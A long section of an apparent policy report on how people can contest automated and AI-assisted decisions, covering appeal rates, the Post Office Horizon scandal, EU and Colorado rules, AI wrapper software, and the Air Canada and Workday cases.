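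Differences between services suggest how much success rates can depend on which denials people appeal. In traditional Medicare, the government-run version, patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. One would expect this if people who appeal only a few denials choose their strongest cases. But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%), though it is unusual in running its own hospitals.

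A regulator should also be slow to praise an insurer for a low reversal rate unless independent doctors recheck a random sample of denials. The rate may be low because the insurer made few mistakes or because it rejected valid appeals.

### A shortfall with no button to dispute it

In Britain's Post Office scandal, sub-postmasters saw shortfalls in their branch accounts that they knew were wrong, but they had no workable way to dispute them. Sub-postmasters are self-employed contractors who run many of the Post Office's branches. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon compared the cash and stock that a branch declared with the amount its transactions implied, and displayed any difference. Software faults caused some of the shortfalls, but the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters pay them.

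At first, a sub-postmaster could hold a disputed sum in a separate account in the branch's books while someone looked into it. The Post Office removed that option in 2005. After that, a branch could not move into its next trading period without clearing a shortfall. The screen let the sub-postmaster pay the money but had no option for disputing the figure. For sums above £150, the sub-postmaster could instead "settle centrally", which moved the amount to an account with the Post Office as a debt.

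A sub-postmaster who wanted to dispute the figure had to accept it on the screen and then telephone a helpline. Some callers were told that nobody else was having problems. Sub-postmasters were asked to explain losses but could see only limited reports for a limited time, while Fujitsu held the detailed records that might have revealed a fault. Those who declared that their accounts balanced, so that they could open the next morning, could later be charged with false accounting.

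In two judgments in 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the system gave sub-postmasters no way to record a dispute. By then, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. Parliament quashed hundreds of those convictions in 2024.

A third option on that screen, "I dispute this amount", would have been cheap to build. To be useful, it would also have had to suspend the debt and send the sub-postmaster the transaction records. Even a count of how often people chose it would have shown the Post Office that branches across the country were reporting the same kind of loss. Managers would then have found it harder to tell each caller that she was the only one with the problem, though the count would not have forced them to act. Some of them defended the system long after they had reason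 to doubt it.

### Extra steps

Appeal routes usually exist, but many are tiring to use. Obstructive design adds small obstacles to filing an appeal and submitting evidence, such as a vaguely labeled link, a requirement to create a new account, a form that loses its contents after ten minutes, or a demand to send the same document again. Even minor obstacles add up. If 10% of the remaining people give up at each of five extra screens, 41% will have given up by the end.

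A long form deters people who have little spare time, have difficulty reading or lack confidence with computers, and these may include claimants who were wrongly refused. If the form halves the number of appeals, it probably also halves the number of well-founded ones.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the state's rules would bar a company from requiring people to open a new account to use their rights. The company could not charge for checking their identity, so it would have to pay for any notarised statement it demanded. It would have to offer at least two ways to submit a request, and it could break the rules by requiring "an unnecessary number of links, steps, or actions".

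Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. One example it gives is a service that is harder to cancel than to join. The article does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or privacy law. It also binds only online platforms, so Ms Dunne's agency could put its appeal form behind nine screens without breaching it.

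### Appeals against platforms

The same Act sets out the rest of the appeal route in more detail than most welfare laws do. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a removed post, a suspended account or a similar decision. The complaint system must be free, electronic and easy to use. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must also tell the user the result and the reasons for it. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software may not make them alone. Platforms run by small businesses are mostly exempt.

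Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied, or who doesn't want to complain to the platform first, can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and a platform that loses must cover the costs. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, so a user can complete every earlier step and still not reach anyone with the power to restore her account.

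By the European Commission's count in early 2026, users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms had reversed roughly 30% of them. The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed some 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

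These rates have the same weakness as the insurers' figures, and they can also include cases the platform lost by default. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions had gone against the platform. Many were default decisions, in which the user won because the platform had not sent the disputed content. These decisions gave the user a result without establishing whether the post broke the rules.

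In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta, which owns both, denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, whoever reviews an appeal sees the same material that led to the first decision. A second review may correct a moderator's careless click, but it can't correct a mistake made because the moderator lacked context, such as not knowing that a photograph of a wound came from a first-aid course.

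### What people want from an appeal

Giving people an appeal does not necessarily make them think better of the process. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment about decisions on Facebook accounts. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured whether people found the decision fair, accountable and trustworthy and felt they had some control. None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions.

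This result seems to conflict with the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which a right to object improved people's ratings of the procedure. The different settings could explain this. A bank customer may expect to be heard, whereas many people already believe that writing to Facebook is pointless, as the paper's title suggests. The disappointing result is a reason to doubt that a new appeal form will repair an organisation's reputation, but it doesn't justify dropping appeals, because neither experiment measured whether an appeal corrected a mistake.

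What participants wrote in their appeals may be the more useful finding. Besides arguing that the decision was wrong, they objected to the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A form with only the question "Which fact is wrong?" has no place for these objections.

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on contesting AI systems and identified five features and six working practices meant to make room for such objections. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices range from consulting people before the system is built to monitoring it in use and letting third parties oversee it.

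On this view, an appeal button added at the end is only one part of a contestable system, and people should be able to dispute the design while it can still be changed. The framework combines other people's proposals, so it can't show which feature corrects the most mistakes. But it includes a benefit of appeals that the chain formula leaves out, because the formula treats each appeal as one person's attempt to change one decision. An agency that records why appeals succeed can also use those records to lower *W*, the number of wrong decisions it makes in the first place.

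### Colorado's deadlines

Colorado's new rules give people a right to ask for human review when software was used in the decision to refuse them. Staney lists the time limits in the text that the Attorney General adopted in November. The deployer has 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to acknowledge a request for human review, and 45 days to complete the review. Crenshaw, commenting on the October draft, describes a 15-day limit for a narrower task, listing the third parties that hold a person's data when the deployer doesn't. The Chamber wanted 45 days for that.

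The 45 days are only part of the wait. The deployer has 30 days after the decision to send its disclosure. If the applicant then asks for more information and waits for the answer before requesting a review, she could get the result 90 days after the refusal, even if she acts immediately at each step. The August draft would pause the harm during a review "where possible". This could keep a tenant in his home, but it does little for an applicant, because the flat she wanted will have gone to someone else.

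Staney also quotes a rule that AI "may not assist" in the review. This guards against automation bias among those who hear appeals, but the drawback is that software is good at some of the work, such as spotting identical wages from two employers. The August draft bars automated decision-making technology, and the Act excludes tools that only organise information, so a simple search of the file is probably still allowed.

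The August draft gave more detail about who should review an appeal and how. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers could not steer the result. The reply would have to give reasons specific to the evidence, not just repeat how the software works in general.

Its examples show how the scope of a review can decide the outcome. In one, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations, but the tenant has proof that an investigation cleared him. Rerunning the software wouldn't help because it never had that information, so the reviewer must read his evidence. In another, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and closes the case without looking at anything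 else. That is fair if the score is right, but if it is based on another person's debts, the review will confirm the mistake.

Such a customer would have to use the right to correct personal data instead. The August draft would have required the company to make the decision again with the corrected data. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, people can correct false facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Ms Dunne could therefore dispute the second wage, which is enough for her, but not the 87. Someone whose data are all accurate but whose circumstances the model handles badly would need the human review.

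A specific reason in the notice helps people choose between these routes. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on the October draft, gives the example of an applicant rejected because her record showed four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve. She can dispute the record, how the employer applied its requirement, or its conclusion. If the notice mentions only "employment information", she can't tell which to try.

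California lets businesses choose between offering an opt-out from the automated process and offering an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including for some hiring tools that assess only ability and do not discriminate unlawfully. Opting out avoids the need for an appeal, but people have to do it before they know whether anything will go wrong.

### The flood of appeals

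Companies object that they cannot have a person reconsider every refusal. SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules* (2026), from a trade association for the securities industry, asks Colorado to let businesses deny human review of high-volume decisions where review would be commercially unreasonable. Its examples are job and credit card refusals. In exchange, the business would have to tell applicants clearly which criteria led to the refusal.

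The Act already limits the right to what is "commercially reasonable". The August draft would have made the company prove that a review was not commercially reasonable, given the company's size, the cost and the harm to the person. Where a refusal severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. SIFMA's proposal would replace this case-by-case test with an exemption for whole categories. Clear criteria would help an applicant who can see that she doesn't meet them, and she could still correct false data. But they would not help someone with an unusual career whom the criteria were never meant to exclude.

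The deadlines are less controversial. AFSA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), from a trade association for consumer lenders, welcomed the 10-day and 45-day limits because they match California's privacy law. Lenders that handle privacy requests already have staff and software for tracking those dates. But reconsidering a loan takes more judgment than sending someone a copy of her data, so they may not have enough reviewers.

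AI could now sharply increase the number of appeals by removing the effort that used to limit them. KFF notes that new tools may help patients and providers appeal denials, and a chatbot can turn a refusal letter into a well-organised objection in seconds. This removes a barrier for people like the claimants in *Goldberg*, who lacked the schooling to argue well in writing.

Making appeals easier to file could reduce the number of mistakes a reviewer can correct. Suppose the invented agency also makes 40,000 correct refusals, and 2,000 of those people appeal, along with 1,600 of the 10,000 who were wrongly refused. At half an hour each, the 3,600 appeals take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one reviewer. If AI tools lead half of all 50,000 refused applicants to appeal, she can still handle only 3,600 of the 25,000 cases. If she takes them at random, she will reach 720 people who were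 wrongly refused, fewer than half as many as before.

The objection holds if the agency changes nothing else. Hiring six more reviewers would solve the problem, but the agency could also reduce the work. It could use a short form to ask each person which fact is wrong and what document shows it, where padding from a chatbot wouldn't help. If 15,000 of the 25,000 appeals disputed a single record that took five minutes to check, the total would fall from 12,500 hours to 6,250. Chatbots can also help people forge payslips, so the agency should confirm any decisive figure with the employer, which it could have done before refusing anyone.

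The insurers' figures also suggest that an overwhelming number of appeals is still some way off. Patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, a substantial rise, but almost nine in ten denials still went uncontested. When an organisation reverses four out of five denials on appeal, much of its appeal work is granting requests it could have granted earlier, either by deciding correctly or by asking for the missing document. An insurer worried about the cost of more appeals could start by phoning the doctor's office before sending a denial.

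## Wrappers and who answers for them

An organisation can correct a mistake on appeal only if it can find out how the mistake happened. That is harder when its software is a wrapper, because one company writes the instructions, another company's model produces the result, and the organisation sees only the result.

Suppose Ms Dunne applies to a hospital for a job as kitchen supervisor. The hospital screens applicants with a tool it rents from a small software company. The tool sends each application to a general language model that a large AI company trained and runs. The hospital is the deployer, the software company makes the wrapper, and the AI company is the model developer.

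### The parts of a wrapper

When Ms Dunne applies, the wrapper assembles a long text for the model. It starts with hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, which might tell the model to judge applicants only on the advertised requirements and to answer in a fixed format. The wrapper then adds retrieved data, such as her résumé, the job advertisement and perhaps profiles of people the hospital has hired before. Filters may remove her name and date of birth before the text reaches the model and block offensive language in the model's answer.

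The wrapper then converts the model's answer into the form shown on its screen, such as a score or a label. The hospital's recruiter has some controls, including a cut-off score, a sort order and buttons for rejecting people. Logs record some of this. The table shows a typical division among the three firms, though contracts vary.

| Part | Model developer | Wrapper company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
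| Model | Controls it and can examine it | Chooses which model to call, sees only its answers | May not know which model it is |
| Hidden instructions | Receives them with each request | Writes them | Usually cannot see them |
| Retrieved data | Receives what the wrapper sends | Chooses what to send | Supplies most of it |
| Filters | Controls those in its own service | Controls the rest | Sees only what gets through |
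| Form of the output | Offers some formats | Chooses the format, sees the full answer | Sees the finished score or label |
| Recruiter's controls | Neither controls nor sees them | Designs them and sets the defaults | Can change some settings |
| Message to the applicant | Sees it only if the model drafts it | Supplies the template | Approves and sends it |
| Logs | Requests and answers, often for 30 days or less | Whatever it chose to record | Whatever the tool displays or exports |

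The model developer receives Ms Dunne's whole résumé but does not know what score the hospital requires or whether a recruiter will read her application. The hospital knows both but may never have seen the instructions that produced her score. Ms Dunne sees the application form and the rejection.

### Different results from the same model

If the wrapper asked for a written opinion, the model might answer like this:

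> She has cooked in a school for six years and meets the hygiene requirement. Her résumé does not mention supervising staff, but she has covered for the head cook, so she may have done it. I would ask her before deciding.

A recruiter who read that would probably phone her. But the hidden instructions require a number from 0 to 100, and the model returns 58. The tool's default cut-off is 60, so she is not on the list the recruiter sees. The doubt about her experience lowered her score, when it could have prompted the recruiter to ask her about it.

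The number also looks more precise than it is. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different scores. If the wrapper sent her application five times, it might get 52, 58, 61, 63 and 66. Three of those scores would put her on the list, but the wrapper sends it only once and shows one score. Even if the model's output includes a note that its confidence is low, the screen may have no place to display it.

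A wrapper can also remove an appeal link by accident. Suppose the model drafts the rejection emails, and the hospital has asked for each one to include a link for requesting human review. The wrapper company later adds a filter that deletes web addresses from the model's text, because models sometimes invent them. Ms Dunne now gets an email saying she can request a review "here", but the word no longer links to anything.

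A regulator who tested only the model would find none of these faults. The wrapper company could fix all of them without changing the model. It could show the written opinion beside the score, score each application several times and display the range, and add the review link after the filter has run.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have begun to decide who answers for such software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought tickets both ways for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week of the first purchase. The airline refused, though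 an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

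Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

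Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not establish whether another company had built the chatbot or supplied its model. Rivers did not need to know, because by his reasoning a company that puts a wrapper on its website is responsible to its customers for what they read there, and any claim against the supplier is a separate matter between the two businesses.

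The decision is a limited guide because it does not bind other courts and it concerned wrong information about a rule, not a judgment about a person. The standard was reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Ms Dunne could not have taken one of her score because it was shown only to the hospital.

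### Workday and the employers that use it

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, instead of the employers that had rejected him. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use the tools, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50.

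The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found candidates for employers. But the same laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had given it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

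Lin focused on the task the employer had delegated, not on whether a person or a program performed it. An employer who sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty does not make an agent of the spreadsheet company, or of the email service that delivers the rejections, because neither tool plays a part in choosing whom to hire.

Workday replied that the word "agent" serves only to make employers liable for what their agents do. Lin tested this with a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer could not be liable for intentional discrimination it knew nothing about. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable if the vendor wasn't either. She dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated on purpose, but let Mobley continue with a disparate impact claim,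 which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever the intention.

At the next stage, the wording on Workday's screens became important because it helps determine who can join the lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed for everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, but one of its tools compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that a "low" could count as a denied recommendation, and she told the two sides to work out whether anything less than "strong" did.

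Who is in the group also depends on the software's settings. Employers can switch Workday's AI features on or off, and the group leaves out applicants whom an employer screened only by its own criteria. HR Dive reports that Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled AI features, despite the company's attempt to exclude applicants screened by a separate product, HiredScore.

Workday has lost several more arguments in 2026. According to HR Dive, Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, though she dismissed some claims under California law and gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them. The corrected claims survived on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held that Workday answers directly for its own part in the hiring,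 whether or not its customers are liable. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends.

These rulings decide who can be sued and for what. No court has found that the tools discriminate. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* says that the tools make no hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control".

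Under Lin's test, the company that sold the hospital its hiring tool looks much like Workday. The model developer is harder to place. It resembles the spreadsheet company in that it sells a general service and may not know that anyone uses the service for hiring. But a spreadsheet only applies a rule that its user chose, whereas the model itself determined Ms Dunne's score of 58. Mobley's case does not settle which comparison is better.

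### Roles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates is on the Act's high-risk list, so in Europe the wrapper company would be the provider of a high-risk system, even though it never trained a model. The hospital would be the deployer. The AI company would be the provider of a general-purpose model and would have separate, lighter duties.

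Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies one, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to trigger by accident. If a hospital cancels its hiring tool and has a recruiter paste résumés into a general chatbot and ask it to rank them, the hospital has probably given the chatbot a new purpose. The hospital would then have to do the risk management, technical documentation and testing that the law requires of a software maker.

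The original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the information and technical access the new provider needs, unless the original provider clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's terms include such a prohibition, the hospital could have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

The duties start at different times.

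| Applies from | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | No inferring people's emotions at work, with narrow exceptions | Wrapper company and employer |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation of a general-purpose model for companies that build on it (2027 for older models) | Model developer |
| 2 August 2026 | Systems that talk to people must make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious | Provider of the system |
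| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including human oversight and logs | Wrapper company and employer |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the model developers' duties since August 2026, so the wrapper company can already expect documents explaining what the model can and cannot do. The hospital must wait another year for similar instructions about the hiring tool. The hospital may wait even longer, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 until its design changes significantly.

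### Developers in Colorado

Colorado's new Act reaches further down the chain in some respects. Under the Act, a developer includes a company that makes a component designed, advertised or contracted for use in software that influences important decisions about people. It also includes a company that modifies general software for that purpose, as the maker of the hospital's tool did. A company is not a developer if its component ends up in such software without its actual knowledge. An AI company that advertises its model for screening job applicants would have difficulty relying on this exception.

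From January, a developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- the known limitations, and when not to use the software;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to the public.

The wrapper company must also tell deployers about updates likely to change the results materially, and under the Act an update can be a change to default settings. If the company raised the default cut-off from 50 to 60, it would probably have to tell the hospital. It can announce updates in public release notes, as long as it alerts each customer to the notes.

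These documents affect what Ms Dunne can learn, because the hospital has to identify the software at her request only as far as the developer has supplied the details. The Act does not expressly require the hospital to name the general model inside the tool. She could therefore receive a complete answer and still not know which AI company's model had read her résumé.

If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides the fault between developer and deployer. Suppose it sets Ms Dunne's loss at $50,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the wrapper company and 30% to the hospital. The wrapper company then owes her $35,000. If the company has gone out of business, other Colorado law determines whether the hospital must pay that $35,000, because the Act creates no new duty to do so.

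The Act also voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor can no longer use its standard contract to make a small employer pay for the vendor's faults. However, the developer is not liable under the Act if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer had not intended, documented or advertised. The intended uses listed in the documentation may therefore matter more to the developer than any indemnity.

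### The model companies' own rules

AI companies also set conditions through their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, including employment, housing, credit, insurance and essential government services. Google's policy on prohibited uses has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in areas such as employment and housing, and requires the business to disclose that it uses AI. But Anthropic applies those requirements only where the output goes to consumers, so they may not cover a tool whose scores go to a hospital's recruiters.

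The model developer can hardly check whether customers comply. It receives a résumé and a request for a number, which look the same whether a recruiter will spend ten minutes on the application or the wrapper will reject it automatically. The policies also require less than they seem to, since an official who approves fifty refusals in ten seconds has arguably reviewed them. Ms Dunne cannot enforce the policies, because they are part of a contract between two companies. The developer can cut off the wrapper company's access, but that would only stop future violations, not reopen her application.

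Usage policies can still have legal effects. Colorado excludes chatbots that give the public information or recommendations if nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and a usage policy prohibits using their output in such decisions. A policy that permits these decisions with human review would probably not qualify. An AI company that wants the exclusion therefore has to turn away customers who would use its chatbot for these decisions, at least formally.

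### Product liability in Europe

EU countries must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless. The new directive covers software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, if it goes on the market after that date.

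The wrapper company would be the manufacturer of its tool. The model developer could be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the tool defective. Someone with a claim against both can recover the full amount from either, and neither can exclude its liability by contract. Courts assess a product's presentation and instructions as well as how it works, so a screen that hid an important warning could itself make the product defective.

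The directive would not help Ms Dunne, because it compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. Lost wages alone do not count, and neither does discrimination. A patient could have a claim if a hospital's triage wrapper dropped the model's warning about chest pain and the patient had a heart attack at home. People wrongly refused a job, loan or benefit must rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessly built AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

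The directive's rules on evidence go further than most. If an injured person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company covered by those rules has a reason to keep good records, because it could lose a case without them.

### What to keep

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a framework for such records. English courts reviewing an official's decision mostly ask whether the official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. Cobbe and colleagues apply the same approach to software, dividing an automated decision into commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. At each of these four stages, an organisation should work out who may have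 to explain what to whom, and record the information needed for that explanation. They call a system "reviewable" if it allows this.

The framework includes details that an audit of a model would miss, such as what the software showed its users and how the organisation communicated the decision. It also calls for records of what actually happened, because staff often depart from the official procedure. Applied to a wrapper, it suggests keeping:

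- the application as the person submitted it, and the other data that the wrapper retrieved;
- the exact hidden instructions, with a version number;
- the name, dated version and settings of the model;
- the model's full answer, and what the filters removed or changed;
- the version of the recruiter's screen, with its labels, sort order and cut-off;
- any interface experiment that was running, and which version this recruiter or applicant got;
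- what the recruiter opened, clicked and changed, and when;
- the message as sent, including its links, and whether it arrived;
- later corrections, appeals and disclosures.

Software companies routinely test designs by showing different versions to different users. Suppose the wrapper company gives half its recruiters a list of every applicant and the other half a list of the top 20 with a "show more" button. If Ms Dunne ranks 23rd, her chances depend partly on which half her recruiter is in. Six months later, the company may have adopted one design and deleted the records of the test. Anyone who opened her file would see the adopted design and could wrongly assume that her recruiter had seen it too.

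The model's version is equally easy to lose. A wrapper can call a model by a general name, which the developer may later point to a newer version, or by a dated name, which refers to the same version until the developer retires it. Once a version is retired, nobody outside the developer can run it. Even the same version might return 61 on a second run instead of 58. The wrapper company cannot count on recreating the original answer, so it has to keep a copy.

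Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything. Storage costs money, detailed files about people can leak, and investigators may not find the important line in a mass of data. Version numbers reduce the storage needed. If a screenshot takes 200 kilobytes, keeping one for each of 10,000 applicants takes two gigabytes. Keeping one screenshot of each of the five designs in use, and a version number for each applicant, takes about one megabyte. The privacy problem is harder because investigators need the same answers and résumés that a thief would want.

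The AI Act will require less than this list. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for certain biometric systems, and does not expressly require a hiring tool to record its hidden instructions or its screen design. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. CK's dispute over her phone contract lasted far longer. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for three years. It requires developers' records to include version identifiers and lists of changes, but only suggests these for deployers.

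### Three firms with part of the file

Suppose Ms Dunne asks the hospital two months later why it rejected her. The hospital has her application, the 58 and the email. The wrapper company has the hidden instructions and the experiment records, and it may still have the full answer with the remark about the head cook. The model developer could have confirmed which version of the model produced the answer, but it deleted the request after 30 days. All three could answer her honestly from their own records without telling her the reason.

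The plaintiffs in the Workday case have met this problem in court. To show a disparate impact, they need to compare how the tools treated older and younger applicants. Records from 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California show that Workday hosts the applicants' data, but that its contracts forbid it to look at their confidential personal details except under a court order. Lin expected that exception to let Workday identify people to notify about the lawsuit. But on 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data as evidence. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court relied on a contract clause under which each customer owns its content, and concluded that Workday lacked the control over the data that the rules for gathering evidence require.

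The same ruling let Workday withhold its own bias tests from the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results in giving legal advice. A reasonable argument for this protection is that a company might test less if it feared having to disclose every bad result. But the plaintiffs must now seek the applicant data from the employers, potentially one by one, and do their own analysis.

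A deployer can prevent some of this before it buys a system. Cobbe and colleagues recommend arrangements that let an organisation audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. They cite an Australian case in which a person applied for information about an automated rent subsidy but could not find out how the system had calculated it, because another company owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it.

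## Which rules for wrappers would work

A large hospital might negotiate audit rights before it rents a hiring tool, but a landlord with forty flats has to accept the vendor's standard terms or do without the software. Protection for his applicants therefore has to come from rules that bind every vendor. Regulators have six main options. They can prescribe the notice, require tests with affected people before launch, limit obstructive design, make companies publish how often people appeal and win, inspect the live interface and its logs, or make model developers supply what wrapper companies need.

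### A tool for screening tenants

Suppose Ms Dunne applies for a cheaper flat. The landlord's wrapper sends her form, her credit file and the results of a court-records search to a general language model. It then shows the letting agent one of three labels, "accept", "check" or "decline". Hers is "decline". The product has six faults:

- The court search returned an eviction case against another woman with the same name.
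- The refusal email gives the reason as "rental history".
- To dispute the refusal, applicants must create an account and upload a notarised copy of their ID.
- The agent's screen shows the label before the file, with "decline" already selected, and he confirms in five seconds.
- The AI company has replaced the model that the wrapper calls, and the new version counts eviction cases that a court dismissed.
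- A filter that the wrapper company added in March deletes the dispute link from refusal emails.

If an American landlord refuses someone because of a screening company's report, federal law already requires the landlord to name the company and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute it. Ms Dunne could find the other woman's case that way, but the flat would probably have gone to someone else by the time she got the report.

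| Rule | What the regulator checks | Who pays | How a company can evade it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed notice | Whether letters follow the form | Regulator designs it, companies change their templates | Fill the boxes with vague phrases | Trials of understanding and of court attendance |
| Testing before launch | The test's design and results | Wrapper company | Pick easy cases or skilled readers, or change the product later | Trials show that a test can compare forms; the case for compulsory tests is argument |
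| Limits on obstructive design | Steps, links and demands for documents | Wrapper company, usually little | Move the obstacle to a phone queue | Trials show that such designs change behaviour; the benefit for appeals is argument |
| Published rates | Counts, definitions and a sample of cases | Wrapper company and deployer | Discourage appeals or relabel reversals | Mainly argument |
| Live inspection | What applicants and agents really see, and the logs | Regulator's staff, company's storage | Show inspectors a cleaner version | Mainly argument |
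| Duties on model developers | Documents, version notices, stored answers | Model developer, then its customers through prices | Forbid a use on paper and ignore it in practice | Argument and a mathematical model |

### The mortgage forms

American mortgages provide the best precedent for a regulator that designs the form. Two federal laws each required their own disclosures, so borrowers got overlapping papers when they applied and again before they signed. Congress told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to combine the disclosures. The bureau hired a research firm, Kleimann Communication Group, which ran ten rounds of interviews on draft forms between January 2011 and July 2012, according to STC, a technical writers' association. CU Times' *Know Before You Owe CFPB Replaces Mortgage Forms* (2013) reports that those interviewed included 92 consumers and 22 people from the industry.

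The bureau then paid for a controlled experiment and finished it before adopting the rule. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes sessions with 858 people in 20 places. Each person got either the old or the new forms, for a fixed-rate or adjustable-rate loan. Some loans were simple, while others had features such as interest-only payments. About half the participants had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years. Everyone had an hour to answer 48 questions, and the main analysis scored 39 of them.

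| Task | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 questions | 59.3% | 76.2% |
| Compare two loan offers | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Understand one offer | 70.0% | 80.5% |
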